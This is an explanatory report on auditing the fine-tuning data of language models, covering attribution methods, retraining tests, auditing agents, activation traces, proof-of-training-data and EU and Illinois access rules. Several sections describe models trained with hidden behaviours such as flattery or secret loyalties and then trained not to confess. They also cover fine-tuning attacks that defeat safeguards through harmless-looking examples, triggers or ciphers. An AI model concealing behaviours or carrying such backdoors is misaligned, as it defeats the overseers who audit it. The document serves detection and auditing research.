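Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a fine-tuning run of about that length. They used LoRA to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model, whose developers had filtered hazardous biology from its pre-training data, on 130 million tokens, most of them related to the missing knowledge. They then removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored as most helpful on a biosecurity test and retrained the model. Its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%, which is the right control. The run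 was much larger than those in earlier tests of MAGIC. But the experiment concerns knowledge that the model learns directly from the data, which should be easier to trace than something like emergent misalignment.

Scoring the training data with a small proxy model also saves compute. A model with one billion weights needs about a seventh as much as one with seven billion. But in Paulo and colleagues' experiments with models of up to 14 billion weights, a model's own scores usually worked better than another model's.

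### Does accuracy hold?

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 400 times on different subsets to test how well four attribution methods predicted the loss on 50 test passages. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The methods that used more of the training record were more accurate. MAGIC replays the whole run, SOURCE uses a few checkpoints, and EK-FAC and TrackStar each use one.

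TrackStar kept 1,024 numbers per weight matrix in this test, while Matlin and colleagues kept 256 for a model more than 50 times as large. Matlin and colleagues also took the document gradients from the pre-trained model and the target gradients from a later, instruction-tuned version, which adds another approximation.

Several explanations for weak scores involve scale. *DebugLM* (2026), which proposes teaching models to report the source of their training data, cites work from 2024 in which attribution became unstable after training in several stages. Frontier models go through many such stages. Matlin and colleagues add that large datasets are mixtures of related and filtered sources, which strains the assumptions behind influence functions.

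It is less clear whether accuracy depends on model size itself. MAGIC's correlation on Gemma-2B was 0.97, about as high as on the much smaller GPT-2. EK-FAC was no better than chance on Gemma-2B, but the training data and subsets also differed between the two models, so the larger size may not be the reason.

Tracing more behaviours makes false positives more likely. Rosser and Lee's main experiment had seven behaviours, four ranking methods and two deletion sizes, or 56 comparisons with random deletion. If none of the rankings worked and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, about three would look successful by chance.

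### Scoring groups instead of documents

Matlin and colleagues studied which parts of the pre-training data support social reasoning and which support scientific reasoning. They considered attribution scores for single documents too noisy to answer this, so they compared groups of documents. A classifier assigned each web document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, giving 576 groups, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. For each of four benchmarks, they averaged the scores of up to 10,000 documents sampled from each group.

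If a document's score is its group's true effect plus independent noise, averaging the scores of 10,000 documents in the group makes the noise 100 times smaller. An effect one-twentieth as large as the noise in a single score is then five times as large as the noise in the average. Averaging does not remove errors that all the documents share, such as those from a poor approximation of the Hessian.

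The group scores for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the scores for any of the other three benchmarks. The scores for those three had correlations of at least 0.53 with one another. The highest-scoring group for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, which is strange and would be worth checking by hand.

That group also makes up less than 0.001% of the tokens in the classified data. Sampling the groups equally measures how much a typical document in each group helps, but an auditor usually wants to know how much the whole group contributed. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the groups by size, technical and tutorial text contributed most to SocialIQA.

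The unlearning test compared the damage to the model from forgetting the 200 highest-scoring documents in a topic with the damage from forgetting random documents from the same topic. Forgetting the high-scoring documents did more damage on SocialIQA. The evidence for a difference was weak on the science and maths knowledge test, and the other two benchmarks showed no significant difference. Because the test selected documents individually, their scores must have contained some information about SocialIQA, even if they were noisy. According to the abstract of a later version on the website of MATS, a research training programme, the selective damage also appeared in two other open models, but which groups were influential depended on the model and its data.

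An auditor of fine-tuning data could group examples by the model that wrote them or by the dataset they came from. This worked for OLMo 2, where removing the examples written by four source models cut harmful compliance by more than 80%. But grouping fails if the responsible examples are spread evenly across the groups, because every group will then have the same average attribution score.

Grouping also doesn't reduce the compute needed for the gradients. The 5.68 million documents were less than 0.5% of the 1.26 billion in the deduplicated pre-training data. With the same compute per document, scoring all 1.26 billion would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours.

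### Single items in image generators

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026, *Nature Communications*) provides direct evidence that single training items matter less to image generators as the dataset grows. Dai and Gifford generated an image, then generated it again with each training item left out in turn, keeping the random noise the same, and recorded the largest change. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the largest change shrank as an inverse power of the number of training images.

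Retraining a generator for every item would have been impractical, so the researchers built each generator from components trained separately on different parts of the data, and averaged the components' outputs. Suppose there are four components and each image goes to two of them. There are six pairs, so six images can each have their own. To remove the image that went to components 1 and 2, the researchers switch both off. Every other image went to a different pair, so at least one of its components is still running. With 20 components, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, enough in principle to give each image in the largest dataset its own combination.

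Switching off components changes the generator in other ways, which could exaggerate an image's effect. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test with ordinary retraining on 256 and 1,024 images of handwritten digits, which took 1,282 models, and the effect again shrank as the dataset grew. It also shrank when they left out all the work of one artist or all the photographs of one person. Each item's smaller share of a larger dataset can't fully explain this, because the effect shrank even when they always removed 1/96 of the data.

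Resemblance also became a less reliable sign of influence. For one output of a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training image was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. Leaving out all of Jones's work hardly changed the output.

Dai and Gifford did not test language models, so their paper is not direct evidence about them. They conjecture that the decline comes from redundancy in the data and would therefore occur in other kinds of model. The career-advice data is redundant, which is consistent with that conjecture. But a language model can memorise a rare fact from very few examples, and the paper does not rule out attribution to large groups of examples.

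If the same decline occurs in fine-tuning, claims about single examples will become very compute-intensive to check. Averaging over $R$ training runs reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{R}$, so when an effect halves, the auditor needs four times as many runs to detect it. If the effect halves whenever the dataset doubles, each doubling requires four times as many runs and twice as much compute per run, so total compute rises eightfold.

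### Frontier models

No published study appears to have applied attribution to a frontier model's full fine-tuning set and checked the result by retraining, though a developer could have done so privately. Xiao and Aranguri scored a complete DPO dataset and reran the training, but their model had only seven billion weights. The Google DeepMind team that studied Gemini 3 Flash used a far more capable model, but trained it on only 10,000 prompts and did not rank the examples. Bergson's run with 72 billion weights shows that the computation can finish on one machine, but it does not show whether the ranking was right.

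## What can an auditor conclude with the data in hand but no way to interpret the weights?

An auditor who can retrain the model can measure how much a group of examples contributed to a behaviour, even if they can't interpret the weights. An auditor who can't retrain it can only predict that contribution, and one without access to the weights can usually identify only which examples resemble the behaviour.

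### Levels of access

Each level in this table includes the methods of the levels above it:

| The auditor has | Methods it adds | What a result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Keyword search, LLM judges, safety classifiers | Which examples resemble the behaviour |
| The dataset and answers from the model | Measuring the behaviour under different conditions | Whether the model misbehaves, and when |
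| The dataset and the weights | Probes, gradient similarity, influence functions | Which examples probably contributed |
| The dataset, the weights and the means to retrain | Removal-and-retraining tests | How much a group of examples contributed |

From the second level on, the auditor also needs the model as it was before fine-tuning, because only comparing the two models shows whether fine-tuning introduced the behaviour.

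The levels don't always come in this order. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading a dataset through an API. A customer whose model misbehaves could delete some examples, pay for a second run and compare the two models without seeing the weights. But they could not compute the model's gradients to decide which examples to delete, so they would have to use a text-based method or gradients from another model.

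### Scores from a substitute model

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested the second option. Their auditor has the whole training set but not the model, and trains a substitute on the same data. They computed TRAK scores with each substitute, then measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of those scores against the real model, retrained on 50 random subsets. Some of the results were:

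| Real model | Substitute | Size relative to the real model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, a language model | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.10 |

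Zhang and colleagues conclude that an auditor who knows the general architecture can guess the details without losing much accuracy. The DistilGPT2 result supports this, but the ResNet-18 result suggests that a wrong guess can greatly reduce accuracy. ResNet-18 shares a family name with ResNet-9, yet its scores were less than a third as accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to design differences, which an auditor who knew only that the model was "a ResNet" could not have taken into account.

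Querying the real model did not help. The researchers trained some substitutes both to fit the data and to imitate the real model's output probabilities. Their outputs became more similar to the real model's, but the LDS hardly changed, probably because two models can give similar answers and still have different gradients.

They also tried computing scores without training a substitute. Scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned model. In the LESS experiments, by contrast, selecting data with the original model's gradients worked barely better than selecting it at random. The GPT-2 task was predicting Wikipedia text, which the original model can already do to some extent. An auditor of emergent misalignment wants to trace a behaviour that the original model doesn't have, so the shortcut may not work there. All the language-model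 scores are also low, even when the substitute has exactly the right design.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose an online shop fine-tunes an open eight-billion-weight model on 10,000 customer-service conversations in which human staff wrote the replies. The model has no connection to the shop's order system, but customers complain that it sometimes says it has issued a refund. An auditor receives the dataset, the starting model, the fine-tuned model and the training recipe. The case and all its numbers are invented.

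The auditor first defines the behaviour measure as the share of replies that claim an action the model can't take. They write 200 customer messages and set aside 100 for testing. A judge model checks ten replies to each test message and finds false claims in 2% of the starting model's replies and 30% of the fine-tuned model's. The auditor can conclude that the behaviour became much more common during fine-tuning. If the rate had been 30% for both models, there would be little reason to look for the cause in this dataset. If it had been close to zero for both, the auditor could conclude only that these messages don't trigger the behaviour, and should ask for the conversations behind the complaints.

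The auditor uses the other 100 messages as queries for attribution. For each one, the auditor pairs a reply that falsely claims a refund with a reply that refers the customer to the staff, then traces the difference between their log-probabilities to the training data. This difference is a reasonable stand-in for the complaint if fine-tuning increased it, so the auditor checks this before ranking the training examples. Otherwise, the ranking would explain something else, and the auditor needs better pairs.

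Next, the auditor ranks the 10,000 conversations twice, using methods that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. One ranking uses gradient similarity, and the other comes from an LLM judge that reads each conversation but has no access to the model. Two random lists of 500 would share about 25 conversations. If the top 500 from each ranking share 200, both methods are probably responding to the same feature of the data, although that feature could be something irrelevant, such as short replies. If they share only 30, which could easily happen by chance, the auditor can't tell which ranking to trust. One may be wrong, or each may have found a different part of the cause, so the auditor should test both lists by retraining.

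The auditor then reads 100 conversations from the top of the gradient ranking and 100 random ones, shuffled so that the auditor doesn't know which are which. In 60 of the top-ranked conversations and five of the random ones, a staff member tells the customer that a refund has gone through. The staff had issued those refunds, so their replies were true. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to say a refund has gone through without being able to issue one.

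Five such conversations in the random sample of 100 suggest about 500 in the dataset, though with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,130. If the reader had seen no difference between the two groups, the auditor would have no explanation, but the ranking could still be right. In subliminal learning, for example, nobody can see the cause in the text.

To test the explanation, the auditor retrains the model several times on the full dataset, once without the top 500 conversations, and 19 times without 500 random conversations, choosing a new set each time. The rate of false claims is 28–33% with the full dataset, 26–33% after the random deletions and 12% after deleting the top 500. The auditor can conclude that the top 500 conversations contributed to the behaviour as a group, but not that each one did. Something else contributed too, because the rate without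 them is still well above the starting model's 2%.

If the rate after deleting the top 500 had been 29%, the auditor would have found no evidence for the ranking. The dataset could still be the cause, because the remaining conversations might teach the model the same false claims. The auditor could try larger deletions, replace the replies instead of deleting them, or fine-tune the starting model on unrelated conversations. If the model fine-tuned on unrelated conversations also made the false claims, the shop's data would probably not be the specific cause.

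In a third possible outcome, the models retrained on the full dataset make no false claims. The original run may have been unusual, or the shop may have handed over the wrong data, recipe or starting model. The auditor should find out why before interpreting any of the deletions.

A report on the successful version could state that removing 500 identified conversations lowered the rate of false claims from about 30% to 12%, while each of 19 random removals of the same size left it at 26% or more. It should include the prompts, the starting model, the controls and the result of every run. It should also state that the auditor deleted conversations without replacing them.

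### Finding the behaviour

The refund audit began with a complaint. Without one, the auditor has to find the behaviour first, because an attribution method needs a measure of the behaviour it is tracing. Clustering prompts and training pairs or looking at differences between gradients can suggest candidates, but most research on this problem has given a person or an AI agent a set of tools and asked what is wrong with the model.

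Marks and colleagues at Anthropic helped establish this approach in 2025 with an auditing game in which a blue team had to identify a hidden objective that a model had been trained to have. Later work has mostly used agents instead of people.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent could identify a model's hidden behaviour without the training data. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

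The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. A similar tool, based on a technique from Anthropic's game, made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and reached 53.2%. Tools that examined the model's activations did worse than these two. These results allow ten guesses, so an auditor limited to one would probably do worse.

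Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave their agent the fine-tuning data. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether a customer had fine-tuned a model to get around its safeguards. Eight of the 13 fine-tuned models came from such attacks and five were benign. In the attack datasets, each example looked harmless on its own to a content filter. The agent gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran 20 audits per model for each set of tools. The detection rates were:

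| Tools | With 1% false positives | With 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, queries and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data was far more useful to the agent than querying the models, and it also helped the agent choose its queries. Several models misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger or used a cipher. The agent could find the trigger or learn the cipher from the training examples, then use it to test the model.

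Detection rates at 1% false positives are imprecise. With five benign models and 20 audits each, that threshold allows one false alarm in 100 audits, so a single unusual audit can change the detection rate a lot. For instance, an auditor with every tool except the one for running code detected 4.2% of attacks at 1% false positives but 59.5% at 5%. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because benign fine-tuning had slightly weakened the model's safeguards.

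Repeating the audit caught more attacks. Egler and colleagues had another agent review ten separate audits that used only data and queries, and investigate further if needed. This agent detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

The agent also had trouble with the same kinds of data as the attribution methods. When only 1% of a dataset was harmful, it needed a tool that summarised every example, because it missed the harmful ones when it read a few at a time. Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of all the attacks. Because the agent judged each dataset as a whole and did not rank examples, the experiment shows that having the data is useful but provides little evidence about the value of attribution scores.

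### Reading the training topic from activations

Although this section assumes that the auditor can't interpret the weights, simple tools can show what the training data were about for some fine-tuned models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this without using the fine-tuning data for 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject.

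The method runs the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_x \left[ a_1(x)_j - a_0(x)_j \right].$$

$a_0$ is the original model's activation, $a_1$ is the fine-tuned model's, and $j$ is the token position. The web text is unrelated to the fine-tuning subject, so we might expect these averages to contain little information about that subject.

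Minder and colleagues interpreted the averages in two ways. They inserted them into the model to see which words it would predict, and they added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". Under the second, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and wrote about high-growth stocks.

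An agent running on GPT-5 then received the activation results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On finer details, the agent with the results got high marks for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

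An auditor who has the dataset can usually see what it is about, so these traces matter most when the text hides the trait. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and the agent identified this from the activation results alone. But the method only shows what the model learned from fine-tuning, so an auditor would still need a way to find the examples responsible.

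The traces also seem to depend on the data being narrow. If every example has the same subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary web documents into a set of 40,000 documents that taught false facts. Adding 4,000 web documents made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less firmly when web text was mixed in, so part of the weakening there may reflect less successful training.

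Models fine-tuned on broad chat data showed few or no traces. The premise that an auditor can't read the weights is therefore too pessimistic for many laboratory models but still reasonable for ordinary post-training. Similarly, in *AuditBench*, activation tools helped somewhat with models trained on documents about one behaviour, but hardly at all with models trained on an equal mix of demonstrations and ordinary conversations. These models differed in other ways too, so the mixing may not be the only reason for the difference.

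### Checking that the dataset is complete

Attribution can rank only the examples the auditor has. If the developer leaves out the examples responsible for a behavior, by mistake or on purpose, the method will still rank another example first.

Activation traces might reveal a large omission from the dataset. Traces of stock-market advice in the refund model, for example, would suggest that the shop had left out some of its fine-tuning data. Nobody appears to have tested the method for this purpose, and mixing in other data would probably defeat it.

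*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a more direct solution called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the training run, including the data in order, the code, the random seeds and the checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether this transcript could have produced the final weights.

One test is to repeat the training between two checkpoints. The result won't match exactly because of hardware noise, so the auditor compares the mismatch with how far the weights moved. If they moved 10 units and the repeated run ends 0.1 units from the claimed checkpoint, the error is 1%. A much larger error suggests that the developer used different data or settings.

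A second test takes less compute because it needs no retraining. It measures how much better the model predicts a training example $z$ than it predicts texts from a set $V$ that it never trained on:

$$M(z, \theta) = \operatorname{mean}_{z' \in V} \ell(\theta, z') - \ell(\theta, z).$$

Suppose the average loss on unseen texts is 3.0 at two checkpoints, and the loss on an example $z$ falls from 2.9 to 2.5 between them. Then $M$, the difference between the two losses, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to one billion weights, $M$ was on average highest just after the model had trained on the text, and then gradually declined. If the developer claims to have used an example at a certain point but $M$ does not rise there, the claim is doubtful. One example is weak evidence, so the test averages over many.

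The second test checks only the examples that the developer declared. To detect undeclared ones, the auditor has to repeat the training and check whether the declared data alone reproduce the checkpoints. The developer must also commit to the random seed and the data order in advance, or they could construct a false run that ends at the same weights.

Choi and colleagues report that verification can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. But they describe their tests as heuristics that don't guarantee detection, and say that any check that uses a practical amount of compute will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points. This is a serious gap for fine-tuning, because Egler and colleagues cite an attack in which ten examples were enough to undermine a model's safeguards.

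Fine-tuning is often short enough for the auditor to repeat the whole run. This would expose large omissions from the dataset, though the effect of a few missing examples on the weights might be hard to distinguish from hardware noise.

The auditor also has to verify the starting model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first and on the declared data afterwards. It proposes a statistical test of whether the first checkpoint is random. That test can't work for fine-tuning, which starts from weights that are already trained. The auditor could instead compare the first checkpoint with a public release of the starting model, if there is one.

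Developers may also refuse to hand over a transcript. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the scheme requires them to disclose confidential data, weights and code. It also lists how to prove that a model was *not* trained on a given dataset as a problem for future research.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could reduce the need for disclosure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which the developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the dataset and the weights so that neither can be changed later, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request the results of calculations they choose. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs of this kind for fine-tuning. According to the survey, proofs of training are at the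 prototype stage, so for now an auditor will usually have to trust the developer or repeat the training run.

### Legal access to fine-tuning data

Recent rules in the EU and Illinois give some auditors extensive access to AI models, but the provisions on access don't explicitly mention fine-tuning data.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose AI models to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluations and can request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

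The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lists what access may include: the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Training data is not on the list, although the list is not exhaustive. This access would let an evaluator compute gradients, but the evaluator would also need examples to compute them on.

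The Commission might be able to get the examples under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it request the provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Whether that covers a complete fine-tuning dataset is open to interpretation. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training data, as Zhang and colleagues note, but an attribution method can't score individual examples from a summary.

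The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The engrossed bill, which predates the final enactment, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its duties under the section on safety frameworks, such as assessing catastrophic risks and publishing reports. An auditor could therefore ask for fine-tuning data if checking those duties required it, but the bill doesn't list the data among the materials. Under the bill, the developer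 may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying, so an attribution study would probably have to run on the developer's computers.
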